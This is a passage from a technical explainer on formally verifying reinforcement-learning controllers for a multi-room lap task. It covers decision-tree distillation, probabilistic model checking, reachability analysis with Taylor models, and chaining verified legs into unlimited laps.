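2. Run the tree, and for every state it visits, record what the teacher would have done there.
3. Add the new records to the old ones and fit a new tree, giving more weight to states where a mistake is expensive.
4. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

VIPER adds the weighting in step 3. The weight of a state s is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) here is the teacher's expected total reward from s, and Q(s, a) is its expected total reward if it takes action a first. The weight is small in the middle of a room, where almost any action is harmless, and large beside a doorway, where the wrong action ends the run.

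The weighting makes trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, with the screen reduced to seven numbers, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967. Small trees are quick to check. Bastani and colleagues asked how far a game state can change before the controller picks a different action. Checking the tree took under three seconds for each of five states. For a neural network, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

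This question concerns only individual steps. A closed-loop proof for a toy version of Pong, in which the ball bounces around a box, showed that a repaired 31-node tree never loses, however long the game lasts. The proof for cart-pole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, covered ten steps of a simplified model.

Checking ten steps was far too few. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for longer horizons and tested three VIPER trees and three trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. All six scored almost perfectly on cart-pole and passed the ten-step check, but none passed at 200 steps. One of the VIPER trees does fail within 200 steps, though from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance of catching the failure.

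VESPA also retrains trees, starting practice runs from counterexamples, the regions where the proof failed. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. König and colleagues suspect that the score fell because practice runs ended at step 200, while scored runs continue to step 500. On mountain car, 53 of 60 runs of the retraining loop ended with a full proof over 200 steps, and the score rose. Without the counterexamples, 46 runs ended with a full proof.

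Trees are hard to verify over long horizons. When a threshold runs through a set of states, the two sides get different actions, so the verifier has to split the set and track each piece. The pieces multiply from step to step, and 40 of the 48 cart-pole runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. A time-varying linear controller has no thresholds, so one set per step can be enough.

How much performance a tree loses depends on the task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports these average rewards for networks and for trees distilled from them, with tree size capped at 1,024:

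| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 94 | 94 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On the last two tasks, which are simulated running and walking robots, the trees lose about half the reward. A bigger tree may help. In 2018 a half-cheetah tree with 9,757 nodes kept 96% of its teacher's reward, although that teacher was less than half as good. Some of the size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. 9Rooms should be at the easy end of this range because it has two state variables and simple dynamics.

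### The gap between teacher and student

A property proved for the student may not hold for the teacher, and the student can fail where the teacher succeeds. In toy Pong, the first tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen, although the network handled that case correctly.

A student can also perform well without being a close copy. *MoËT* (2019), which combines several small trees, separates reward (how well the student performs) from fidelity (how closely it follows the teacher). *Non-divergent Imitation for Verification of Complex Learned Controllers*, by Abdelzad, Lee and colleagues, found that on cart-pole, VIPER's trees disagreed with the teacher more often than trees from plain copying did, with peaks in disagreement in the first 20 steps.

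They propose counting the steps before student and teacher first choose different actions, and argue that the rate of agreement per step is the wrong measure even when it is high. Once their actions differ, the two may be in different states, so later agreement no longer shows that they are on the same path.

Even rare disagreements between student and teacher add up in an endless task. If the two agree on 99.9% of steps and a lap takes 80 steps, they disagree once every 12.5 laps on average. If disagreements are independent, the chance of 100 laps without any is about 0.03%. Many disagreements will be harmless, but the student's proof doesn't show which ones.

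Sampling can provide evidence that a distilled tree behaves much like the original network, but it can't prove that the two are equivalent. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the networks controlling a group of simulated drones on a 20 × 20 grid into trees that agreed with them 97.9% of the time. Over 200 steps, that is about four disagreements per drone. Verification found that the trees had a collision probability of 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. Results from simulating the original networks were within 0.6 percentage points of the verified values. This is useful evidence about one mission of limited length, but it isn't a proof about the networks.

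The simplest remedy is to deploy the student, as Wang and Zhu do in 9Rooms. The network is then only a training aid, and the agent runs the verified controller.

Where the student performs too poorly for that, an engineer can try to bound the effect of disagreement. Two controllers with continuous actions will hardly ever output exactly the same values, so the bound is on the size of the difference. Suppose the network's action is always within 0.05 of the student's on each axis. An action moves the agent by a tenth of its value, so using the network amounts to using the student with up to 0.005 units of extra noise per step. If the student's proof still holds when the noise limit rises from 0.005 to 0.01, it also covers the network. However, the 0.05 bound must hold at every state in the student's computed sets, and distillation doesn't ensure this because it minimises the average difference.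 Proving the bound requires analysing the network itself, but only one step at a time.

A third option is a shield, which Wang and Zhu used in 2024. The shield uses the network's action if every possible next state lies inside one of the sets already verified for the student. Otherwise it uses the student's action. Across ten tasks, the shield used the student's action between 1% and 49% of the time, and in most tasks the shielded network earned about as much reward as one trained without safety constraints.

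As published, this shield guarantees only safety. It accepts a next state that belongs to an earlier step of the student's schedule, so the network could stay in a verified region and never reach the next room. For a leg, the shield would have to require that the state after step t lie in the student's set for step t + 1. The agent would then arrive on time, but the student would probably have to take over from the network more often.

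## Checking a controller on a finite grid

On a grid, a computer can list every situation the agent can be in and check each one, which is known as model checking. This method doesn't over-approximate any sets, so the answer is "unknown" only if the computer runs out of time or memory.

In this example, each of the four rooms of the 9Rooms lap has 5×5 cells, so together they form a square of 10×10 cells. The cell in column x and row y, counted from the bottom left, is written (x, y). The targets are the centre cells: A is (8,3), B is (8,8), C is (3,8) and D is (3,3). Walls separate the rooms, with one opening halfway along each shared wall. On the way from A to B, the agent goes through the opening between (8,5) and (8,6). It moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step, and moving into a wall counts as a crash. The shortest lap takes 20 steps.

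### The product model

The agent's cell alone doesn't show how far the agent has got with the task. The checker therefore works with product states that each pair a cell with a stage of the task, defined as the next target due. With 100 cells and four stages, there are 400 product states. The stage plays the role of the internal state in a Büchi automaton.

The checker processes each product state as follows:

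1. It asks the controller for its action.
2. It moves the agent. If the move hits a wall, it marks the product state as a crash.
3. If the agent has arrived at the target that is due, it advances the stage. After D, the stage returns to "A due".

The stricter task, which forbids visits out of turn, needs no extra states. The checker only has to mark more of the existing states as failures, such as being in cell C or D while B is due.

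If the controller has memory, the product state must also include the memory state, because the controller may act differently on two visits to the same cell at the same stage. A controller with eight memory states brings the total to 3,200 product states.

### Lasso-shaped runs

Suppose the controller and the environment are both deterministic, so every product state has exactly one successor. There are only 400 product states, and a run of 400 steps passes through 401 of them, counting the start and any repeats. At least one state must therefore occur twice, and from then on the run repeats itself. Every endless run is thus a path that leads into a cycle, a shape known as a lasso.

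A run succeeds forever if no state on the path or the cycle is a crash and the stage advances at least once on the cycle. One advance is enough because a cycle that moves on from the stage "B due" can return to it only through C, D and A.

The checker follows the transitions from each possible starting state until it reaches a state it has already classified. This takes at most 400 queries to the controller, and the result holds for any number of laps.

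A counterexample to task completion is also a lasso. Suppose the controller goes up at (8,5) but down at (8,6) while B is due. After visiting A, the agent moves like this:

(8,3) → (8,4) → (8,5) → (8,6) → (8,5) → (8,6) → …

After the fourth step, the agent is back in a product state it has already visited, so it will loop forever without hitting a wall or reaching its goal. A counterexample to safety is simpler because it is just a path whose last move hits a wall.

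Either kind of counterexample shows which decisions to examine. To break the cycle above, an engineer has to change the action at (8,5) or (8,6), and the sensible choice is to go up at (8,6). The engineer can override that one action or retrain the controller with practice runs that start on the cycle. In both cases the engineer has to rerun the whole check, because other runs may pass through the changed state and retraining can alter decisions anywhere on the grid.

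### Random slips and bottom components

Now suppose the floor is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 90% and slips to each side with probability 5%. A product state then has several possible successors, each with a probability. Because the controller is fixed, no choices remain open, and the product model is a Markov chain. A run can return to the same state and continue differently, so a repeated state no longer proves that the run will loop forever.

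Bottom strongly connected components, or bottom components for short, take the place of cycles. A set of states is strongly connected if the agent can get from each state in it to every other. A strongly connected set is a bottom component if no transition leads out of it. A state that leads only to itself, such as "crashed", is a bottom component of size one.

In a finite Markov chain, a run enters some bottom component with probability one and then visits every state in it infinitely often, again with probability one. A bottom component is therefore good if it contains no crash and the stage advances somewhere in it, and bad otherwise. The probability of succeeding forever is the probability of ending up in a good component. Writing p(s) for this probability from state s, and P(s, s′) for the probability of moving from s to s′, the checker solves the linear equations

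p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · p(s′), summed over all successors s′,

with p = 1 in good components and p = 0 in bad ones.

In the four rooms, the result depends on whether slipping into a wall counts as a crash. If the agent just stays where it is, as in MiniGrid, a sensible controller circles forever with probability one. If the slip counts as a crash, every controller that keeps circling eventually crashes with probability one. For example, an agent going up from (8,5) may slip left to (7,5). The only move there without an immediate risk is down, and on that move it may slip left again into the corner (6,5), where any move can end in a wall. These three slips in a row have a probability of only one in 8,000, but the agent has to pass through the openings on every lap, so "crashed" is the only bottom component that its runs can end in.

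The risk inside a good component is exactly zero, so on a finite grid a success probability strictly between zero and one can come only from risks the agent faces before it enters such a component.

Whether a component is good depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. A result of probability one therefore still holds if the slip rate turns out to be 8% instead of 5%. Results between zero and one are more sensitive to such changes. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) analyse a children's board game in which the best strategy wins with probability 0.63. When they let the probability of each die face vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6, the best winning probability could be between 0.43 and 0.80.

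### Checking a neural network state by state

Storm and PRISM are the best-known programs for these calculations. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) connects Storm to learned controllers. It begins at the starting state, computes the network's action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until there are none left. In a taxi task, the network's runs reached 252 of 8,576 states.

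The tool uses only the network's outputs, so the network can have any size or architecture. The result applies to the network itself, so distillation is unnecessary when the grid is small enough to list.

One example is Frozen Lake, a 4×4 grid of ice with four holes and a goal in the far corner. The agent moves as intended a third of the time and slips to either side the rest of the time. Storm calculated that a trained network falls into a hole with probability 0.18. The values for individual cells, numbered row by row from 0, show where this happens. The agent always gets safely to cell 9, but if it slips from there to cell 10, its chance of reaching the goal drops to 0.76. It falls only into the hole at cell 5, and only from cell 6, where the network chooses "left", towards the hole.

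That choice may not be a mistake, because cell 6 lies between two holes and going up or down would risk slipping into either of them. A model checker can settle such questions by computing the best result that any controller could achieve and comparing the network's result with it. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) makes this comparison for a network that schedules repairs on three bridges. The network violated the safety requirement with probability 3.5% over 20 simulated years, while the achievable minimum was 0%, so the risk came from the network's decisions. The tool can also replace one action with another wherever the network chooses it, then repeat the check to measure how much that action contributes to the risk.

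Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, applied the same procedure to five small language models. A prompt described the current state, and a fixed random seed ensured that the same prompt always produced the same action. On Frozen Lake, four of the models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it could never reach the goal either, because its runs reached only four states and the goal is at least six moves from the start. Checking safety alone would not reveal this. Checking a version of DeepSeek-R1 that reasons at length before answering took more than four hours for 17 states.

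Decision trees can make a controller on a grid easier to read, though the check doesn't require them. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slippery maze. The fastest controller needs 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit, and the smallest tree that represents it has four levels of tests. A tree with two levels needs 13.3 steps. The paper's program searches for the best tree up to a given depth and computes the performance of candidates from the model instead of imitating a teacher. In a task with 1.5 million states, it reduced an existing tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance.

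### Controllers with memory

An agent that sees only the cells around it can't always tell where it is, since two rooms may look the same from inside. It has to remember what it saw earlier. Recurrent neural networks do this by carrying a hidden state, a list of real numbers, from each step to the next. A product model that included the hidden state would have infinitely many states.

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, solve this problem by extracting a finite-state controller from the network. This controller has a limited number of memory nodes. For each node and each possible observation, a table gives the action, or a probability for every action, and the next node. The method has four steps:

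1. Storm computes a controller for an agent that can see the whole grid. The program simulates runs, records what the real agent would have observed, and trains a recurrent network to imitate the actions.
2. The program inserts a layer that rounds the hidden state to B numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3^B combinations. The ones that occur in simulated runs become the memory nodes.
3. The program combines the finite-state controller with the grid and checks the resulting Markov chain.
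4. If the check fails, the program collects the critical states, which are pairs of a memory node and a grid state from which success is too unlikely. It uses them to decide what to improve.

Whether the program retrains the network or extracts a new controller depends on how the current controller distributes probability over actions in the critical states. If the distribution is almost even, the network was probably trained on too few examples, so the program generates new runs from those states and retrains it. If the controller clearly favors one action and still fails, the program extracts a new controller with more memory.

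A small example from the paper shows the second case. Three cells look identical to the agent, which should reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory node that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3, and the check returns two critical states. The controller's choice of action is certain in both states, so more training data wouldn't help. With a second memory node, the controller can go up first and then down, which meets the requirement.

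Endless tasks also need a record of progress. Carr and colleagues use a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts a run that visits certain states infinitely often and others only finitely often. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton would not work here because the correct choice of transition could depend on slips that have not happened yet.

Their benchmark Slippery is close to a lap. The agent has to go back and forth between two cells forever without touching a fixed obstacle, and it slips to each side with probability 0.1. They ran the method both with and without the automaton:

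| Grid | States | Success without automaton | Time | Success with automaton | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 460 | 0.80 | 180 s | 0.85 | 201 s |
| 5×5 | 730 | 0.89 | 213 s | 0.91 | 355 s |
| 10×10 | 2,980 | 0.98 | 281 s | 0.98 | 651 s |
| 20×20 | 11,980 | 0.99 | 2,385 s | 0.99 | 3,312 s |

The automaton improved the controllers on the two smallest grids but required extra time on every grid. A version of PRISM that computes controllers directly did better on the 4×4 and 5×5 grids, with values of 0.90 and 0.93, but ran out of memory on the 10×10 grid.

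On the largest grid, 99% of runs go back and forth forever. Since these Markov chains are finite, the other 1% must fail before they enter a good component.

Another benchmark, Navigation, involves a single trip past a moving obstacle. On a 30×30 grid with about four million states, the method reached a success probability of 0.97 after 17 hours. On a 40×40 grid, it exceeded the time limit of 100,000 seconds. Checking takes little of the total time on small grids. One run on a 5×5 grid took 312 seconds, including 206 seconds for training and about two for checking.

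Marzari and colleagues classify this method as step-wise in their survey, but the method checks the closed loop over an unlimited horizon. As with any distilled controller, the guarantee applies to the finite-state controller but not to the recurrent network it was distilled from.

Newer methods need very little memory. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train the recurrent network by trial and error and let the user set the number of memory nodes. Three nodes were enough for seven models with up to 520,000 states. On the largest, a drone task, the network succeeded in 61% of simulated runs, and the extracted controller had a verified success probability of 0.58. A leading program that searches for finite-state controllers without a network reached 0.40 on the drone task but did clearly better on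 a rock-sampling task. These tasks all end when the agent reaches a target. For a lap, the model would also need to include the task stage, and the target would be a good component.

### State explosion

Each variable that the product model tracks multiplies the number of states. The 100 cells in the four rooms, combined with four stages and eight memory states, give 3,200 states. An obstacle that can be in any cell raises this to 320,000, and a second one raises it to 32 million.

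Gross and colleagues ran into this limit in 2022 with an agent that has to avoid two moving obstacles. On a 10×10 grid, the three positions alone give a million combinations. Before they fixed the controller's choice of actions, the model had 119 million transitions, too many for a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Fixing those choices reduced this to 29 million, and the check succeeded. The number of states hardly fell, because the slips and the obstacles could still lead to every combination. Building the model took 52 minutes and checking it took less than four. The check also succeeded on an 11×11 grid but failed on a 12×12 grid, which had almost three million states.

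On the 10×10 grid, the trained controller collides after 471 steps on average. Because this average is finite, the controller eventually collides with probability 1.

Bisimulation minimisation reduces the size of such models by merging states that behave alike. In the board game of Volk and colleagues, it removed 95% of about 22,500 states. In the four rooms, it could treat two identical obstacles as interchangeable, which would reduce their 10,000 ordered pairs of positions to 5,050 unordered ones, and the 32 million states to about 16 million. But this works only if the controller acts the same when the obstacles swap places, and a trained network may not.

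The other technique stores the model as a decision diagram, a graph in which similar parts share the same nodes. The board game's 44,954 transitions fit into a diagram of 946 nodes. This helps only if the controller also has a compact description. A small decision tree does, but a tool like COOL-MC has to query a network state by state.

Neither technique makes a continuous room finite. An engineer could divide the floor of 9Rooms into 90,000 squares, each 0.01 units wide, but two positions in the same square can lead to different squares at the next step, even without noise. The checker would have to allow for every square the agent might reach, so it would be over-approximating again.

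## Proving one leg between two rooms

For rooms with continuous positions, a verifier can prove a leg by reachability analysis, which follows whole regions of positions:

1. Start with the entry set, which contains every position where the leg may begin.
2. Compute a set that contains every position the agent can reach one step later, for every start in the current set and every allowed value of the noise.
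3. Check the new set against the walls, and stop if they overlap.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the leg's last step, then check that the final set lies inside the target region.

If the current set contains every position the agent can be in, the next set contains every position it can be in one step later, and the same holds for all later sets. Because the sets are over-approximations, a check can fail even when the property holds, but any property that passes does hold.

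The target check applies to a single step, which Wang and Zhu estimate by simulating the trained network. Every run must be in the target region at that step. A controller fails the check if some runs arrive early and leave before that step, even if every run reached the target at some point.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent must travel one unit, from the centre of one room to the centre of the next, in 20 steps. Let x be its position along the direction of travel. The entry set runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and the target region from 0.9 to 1.1. The wall at the far end of the second room begins at x = 1.45. The agent moves by the 9Rooms rule, but the noise can shift it by up to 0.02 per step, four times the limit in *VeRecycle*.

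The controller follows a reference point c(t) = 0.05·t, which moves at constant speed from 0 to 1:

a(t) = 0.5 + 5 · (c(t) − x(t))

The constant 0.5 keeps the agent level with the reference, and the second term corrects any deviation with a gain of 5. This is a time-varying linear controller, the kind that Wang and Zhu obtain by distillation. Substituting it into the rule of motion and subtracting the new reference position gives

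x(t+1) − c(t+1) = 0.5 · (x(t) − c(t)) + w(t).

Each step therefore halves the agent's distance from the reference and then adds at most 0.02 of noise. If r is the half-width of the set around the reference, its next value is

r′ = 0.5·r + 0.02.

The half-width starts at 0.1, falls to 0.07 and then 0.055, and settles near 0.04. After 20 steps the agent is between 0.96 and 1.04, inside the target region, and no set on the way touches the far wall. The action stays between 0 and 1, so the clipping at −1 and 1 has no effect.

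The sideways direction works the same way, with a fixed reference. By the time the agent passes through the doorway, around step 10, its sideways half-width is about 0.04, so it fits through a doorway slightly more than 0.08 wide.

Without feedback to correct for noise, the controller would apply the action 0.5 at every step, and the half-width would grow by 0.02 per step until it reached 0.5. The final set would run from 0.5 to 1.5, which overlaps the wall. This failure is real, because an agent that starts at 0.1 and gets the maximum push forward at every step would end up at 1.5.

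### The dependency problem

A verifier that uses plain intervals, like the tool in the earlier braking example, gets a very different result for the safe controller. Positions with half-width r give actions with half-width 5r, which move the agent by up to 0.5r either way, and the verifier adds the two intervals:

r′ = r + 0.5·r + 0.02 = 1.5·r + 0.02

The correction that should shrink the set now enlarges it.

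| Step | Half-width with feedback | Half-width without feedback | Plain intervals, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.120 | 0.170 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.140 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.042 | 0.200 | 1.023 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.300 | 8.033 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.500 | 465.5 |

The last column does not account for action clipping. With clipping, the computed interval would grow more slowly, but it would still be five units long after 20 steps, although the floor is only three units wide. This calculation makes the safe controller look worse than no feedback.

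This is an instance of the dependency problem, which arises when a variable occurs more than once in a formula and interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as independent. *Reachability Analysis of Non-Linear Hybrid Systems Using Taylor Models* (Chen, 2015) gives the example of x − x² for x between −1 and 1. The true range is −2 to 0.25, but interval arithmetic gives −2 to 1 because it subtracts the smallest value of x² from the largest value of x. Rewriting the formula as x·(1 − x) widens the result to −2 to 2, although the function is the same.

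In the worked example, collecting the two occurrences of x(t) before inserting intervals solves the problem. A general tool needs to do this automatically, including for nonlinear formulas.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval called the remainder. The polynomial approximates how a quantity depends on the starting state, and the remainder bounds the polynomial's error. For example, eˣ lies within 0.8 of 1 + x for x between −1 and 1. In the lecture slides *Hybrid Systems*, Ábrahám shows that adding the term x²/2 reduces the remainder to ±0.3. Chen includes terms up to x⁴ and gets a remainder of about ±0.023.

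To add two Taylor models, a tool adds their polynomials and their remainders separately. Multiplying them can produce terms of a higher degree than the tool allows. The tool removes these terms from the polynomial and adds an interval containing their values to the remainder. The result still contains every true value, but it no longer includes how the removed terms depend on the starting state.

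For the worked example, write the entry set as x(0) = 0.1·z, where z can be anything from −1 to 1. The controller's formula gives the action 0.5 − 0.5·z. Both expressions contain the same z, so a position further forward goes with a weaker push. Leaving out the noise, the next position is

x(1) = 0.1·z + 0.1 · (0.5 − 0.5·z) = 0.05 + 0.05·z.

The two z terms partly cancel, as they should. Plain intervals would have given a half-width of 0.15 instead of 0.05.

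This precision can require storing many terms. According to Chen, a polynomial of degree k in n variables can have up to (n+k)!/(n!·k!) terms. For degree 4, the maximum is 15 terms with two variables and 1,820 with twelve, whereas an interval always needs two numbers.

### How Flow* follows the agent

Wang and Zhu built their verifiers on Flow*, a program that computes Taylor models for systems whose motion follows a differential equation. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan, in *Flow*, describe how it works. For each short time step, the program does the following:

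1. It computes a polynomial in the starting state and the time that approximates the motion.
2. It picks a candidate remainder and tests it by inserting the resulting Taylor model into the differential equation and integrating. If the result lies inside the candidate, the Taylor model contains the true motion.
3. If the test fails, it either halves the time step or raises the degree of the polynomial, depending on the settings, and tries again.
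4. It evaluates the Taylor model at the end of the time step, which gives the starting set for the next one.

Adjusting these settings during the run saves time. On one benchmark, in which a vessel moves through a grid of cells, Flow* took 567 seconds with fixed settings, 117 with adjustable time steps and 61 with adjustable degrees.

At the start of each control step, Wang and Zhu's 2023 verifier has a Taylor model of the possible states. It evaluates the controller's formula on this model to get a Taylor model of the action, and Flow* then computes the motion until the next control step. To check a set of states against the unsafe areas and the target, the verifier encloses the set in a tight box. A set that lies diagonally across a doorway can therefore fail the check even if the set itself fits through.

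When a differential equation describes the motion, the computed sets also cover every moment between two control steps. 9Rooms defines the motion only from one step to the next, so its walls still need the extra margin described earlier.

Clipping needs special treatment because it isn't a polynomial. If the computed action stays within the limits, as it does in the worked example, the tool can ignore the clipping. Otherwise it can split the problem into cases. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does this by finding the part of the set where each case applies and computing the result for that part.

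### Why the error builds up

Taylor models keep the link between position and action only in the polynomial. Tools usually process the remainder with interval arithmetic, so the dependency problem can return there.

The noise in the worked example shows this. Suppose the tool puts the noise into the remainder. After one step the remainder is ±0.02. In the next step, it enters the calculation twice, through the position and through the action, and the tool cannot match the two copies. The half-width of the remainder therefore follows the rule 1.5·r + 0.02 and reaches 133 after 20 steps, although the polynomial part has shrunk to almost nothing. If the tool instead gives the noise of each step its own variable, n₁, n₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1, the copies can cancel:

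x(2) = 0.1 + 0.025·z + 0.01·n₁ + 0.02·n₂

The coefficients of the variables add up to 0.055, the correct half-width. However, the polynomial now gains a variable at every step.

A second source of error is the wrapping effect, which comes from the shape of the sets. Suppose a square region turns by 45 degrees at each step without changing size. A tool that stores only upright boxes has to enclose the tilted square in a box about 1.41 times as wide. At the next step, the tool turns this larger box and encloses it again. After 20 steps, the true region is an upright square of the original size, but the computed one is 1,024 times as wide.

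Wang and colleagues reduce this error by drawing a new box only at the end. Until then, their program stores the original box and the transformations applied to it, which it multiplies together. In the rotation example, the result would be exact. They use this technique inside the neural network, where each layer transforms the previous layer's remainder. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) applies a similar idea over time. It distinguishes concrete analysis, which computes one set after another, from symbolic analysis, which treats several steps as a single problem.

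Small errors can become large on a long leg. If each step enlarges the existing remainder by 10%, an error of 0.001 from the first step grows to 0.006 by step 20, which is harmless. By step 50 it reaches 0.107, more than the half-width of the target region.

### Why neural networks make it worse

The simplest way to include a network is to compute the range of its possible outputs and treat every action in that range as possible at every position. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) calls this the input-output approach. This approach has the same flaw as the plain intervals in the worked example. Even with the exact output range, the analysis would still produce the rule 1.5·r + 0.02 for a network that behaved just like the safe controller.

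A tool can preserve the link by passing a Taylor model through the network layer by layer, but each layer adds to the remainder. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. ReLU has a kink at zero, so an ordinary Taylor expansion does not work there. *ReachNN* (2019) instead uses Bernstein polynomials, which need only the function's values at evenly spaced points.

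For inputs between −1 and 1, the simplest such approximation of ReLU is 0.5·x + 0.25, with a remainder of ±0.25. A quadratic approximation halves the remainder. If the input is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, there is no error. Small sets therefore pass through a network much more accurately than large ones, and a set that has grown in earlier steps picks up more error in later ones.

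A more accurate approximation of one layer doesn't always give a better final result. Wang and colleagues compare two polynomials for the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. The polynomial with the smaller remainder led to an error of about ±0.047 when combined with the previous layer, while the other led to ±0.025. Their program therefore tries both kinds of polynomial and keeps the one with the better combined result.

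*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that passing Taylor models through networks is often too imprecise with linear polynomials and too computationally demanding with higher-degree ones. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) used small networks for their robot because accumulated error increases the computation needed to verify larger ones. Even so, they checked only the network's possible actions at individual states and did not follow the robot through a whole leg.

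Long computations can also end without a usable result. In Wang and Zhu's 2023 tests, the network verifier ReachNN* ran for over 13,000 seconds on a benchmark with a cart on a spring, but the reachable sets it computed were too imprecise to prove anything.

### Splitting, shortening and simplifying

Splitting the entry set into pieces makes Taylor models much more accurate, because the error of a degree-k polynomial shrinks roughly with the (k+1)th power of the width of the piece. For a cubic polynomial, halving the width divides the error by about 16.

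Plain intervals gain little from a single split, as the braking example showed. Splitting again at every step works much better. If the tool merges the pieces after each step and cuts the result into new pieces of half-width 0.01, the total half-width follows

r′ = 0.5·r + 0.03

and settles at 0.06, which is small enough for the target region. This takes between six and ten pieces per step. With two position variables it takes up to 100, and with the six state variables of a simulated drone up to a million.

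A shorter leg gives errors fewer steps to grow. The engineer can add an intermediate region, for instance in the doorway, and prove each half separately, provided the first half ends inside the entry set of the second. Each new leg also starts with a fresh Taylor model, whose polynomial describes the whole entry set and whose remainder is zero. The polynomial now covers the error left over from the previous leg, so the controller's corrections can shrink that error like any other deviation.

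If the tool in the worked example puts the noise into the remainder but starts a fresh Taylor model every two steps, the half-width settles at about 0.067 and the proof succeeds. If it starts a fresh model every four steps, the half-width settles at about 0.173 and the proof fails. But in two dimensions, fresh starts cause wrapping when they replace a tilted set with a box.

The third remedy is a linear controller. In 9Rooms, as long as no clipping occurs, it produces no higher-degree terms and adds no approximation error apart from rounding. If the dynamics are nonlinear, as in the mountain car task, some error remains.

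### Rounding

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the verifier's arithmetic has small rounding errors. A sound tool rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. In Chen's example, the product of 0.872915 and 7.921103 is about 6.9144496. A computer that keeps six decimal places would store it as the interval from 6.914449 to 6.914450, which contains the true value. In a Taylor model, the tool can add a coefficient's rounding error to the remainder.

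Even the number 0.1 in the 9Rooms rule must be rounded, because it has no exact binary form. The verifier in *TERA* (Iraky and Sogokon, 2026) uses GNU MPFR, a library for high-precision arithmetic, to do its rounding.

The verification tool's rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the noise, but a tool that ignores them could report "proved" for a set that extends just past the edge of the target. The computer that runs the controller also rounds its results, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't cover those errors unless the engineer adds a small allowance to the noise limit.

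### Unsafe controller or coarse verifier?

Wang and Zhu list three possible causes of a failed proof: a real violation, approximation error, and states between control steps that the training program does not cover.

A single failing run is enough to disprove safety, but random simulation is a poor way to look for one. In the worked example without feedback, even an agent that starts at the front edge of the entry set needs a total push of 0.35 from the noise to reach the wall. If the noise follows a triangular distribution, that is nearly ten standard deviations, so random runs would practically never produce a collision. A search for the most harmful noise finds the collision at once by pushing the agent forward as hard as possible at every step. For other controllers, the engineer can use an optimisation program to search for the worst start and noise.

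If the search finds nothing, the engineer can make the verifier more precise and see how the result changes. With plain intervals and repeated splitting, the safe controller's final half-width falls from 0.08 to 0.06 and then 0.05 as the half-width of the pieces shrinks from 0.02 to 0.01 and 0.005, approaching the true value of 0.04. A violation that shrinks with every refinement like this suggests that the verifier is too coarse. Without feedback, the final half-width stays at 0.5 however small the pieces are, and a violation that persists in this way suggests a real fault.

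Another option is to compute an under-approximation, a set that contains only states the system can reach. If this set overlaps a wall, the controller is unsafe. In *Under-approximate Flowpipes for Non-linear Continuous Systems*, Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám compute such sets by using Taylor models to follow the motion backwards in time. A state is certainly reachable if every position it could have come from lies inside the entry set.

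*POLAR* (2021) points out that no program can decide for every system with a neural controller whether the system can reach a given state, so some cases may remain undecided. The engineer can then use the failed proof to retrain the controller, as Wang and Zhu do, without finding out whether the original controller was safe.

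## Extending the proof to unlimited laps

Reachability analysis can follow an agent through one leg, but running it for longer can't prove that the agent will circle forever, because the computation has to stop after some number of laps. The verifier's errors usually make the result useless well before then. Wang and Zhu avoid the long computation with a method they call VEL-∞. It verifies each leg once, starting from the leg's whole entry set, and checks that the leg ends inside the next leg's entry set. If the last leg ends inside the first leg's entry set, the agent can repeat the lap forever.

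Chaining controllers in this way is an older idea from robotics. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) uses the word "funnel" for the region in which a controller keeps a robot. The motion may start anywhere in the funnel's inlet and ends in its outlet. Two funnels can be joined into a longer one if the outlet of the first lies inside the inlet of the second. Burridge and colleagues defined this kind of chaining in 1999 for controllers that could each run for an unlimited time, and the 2016 paper adapts their definition to motions of limited length. A chain of funnels can be repeated for unlimited laps if its last outlet lies inside its first inlet.

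### The theorem and its proof

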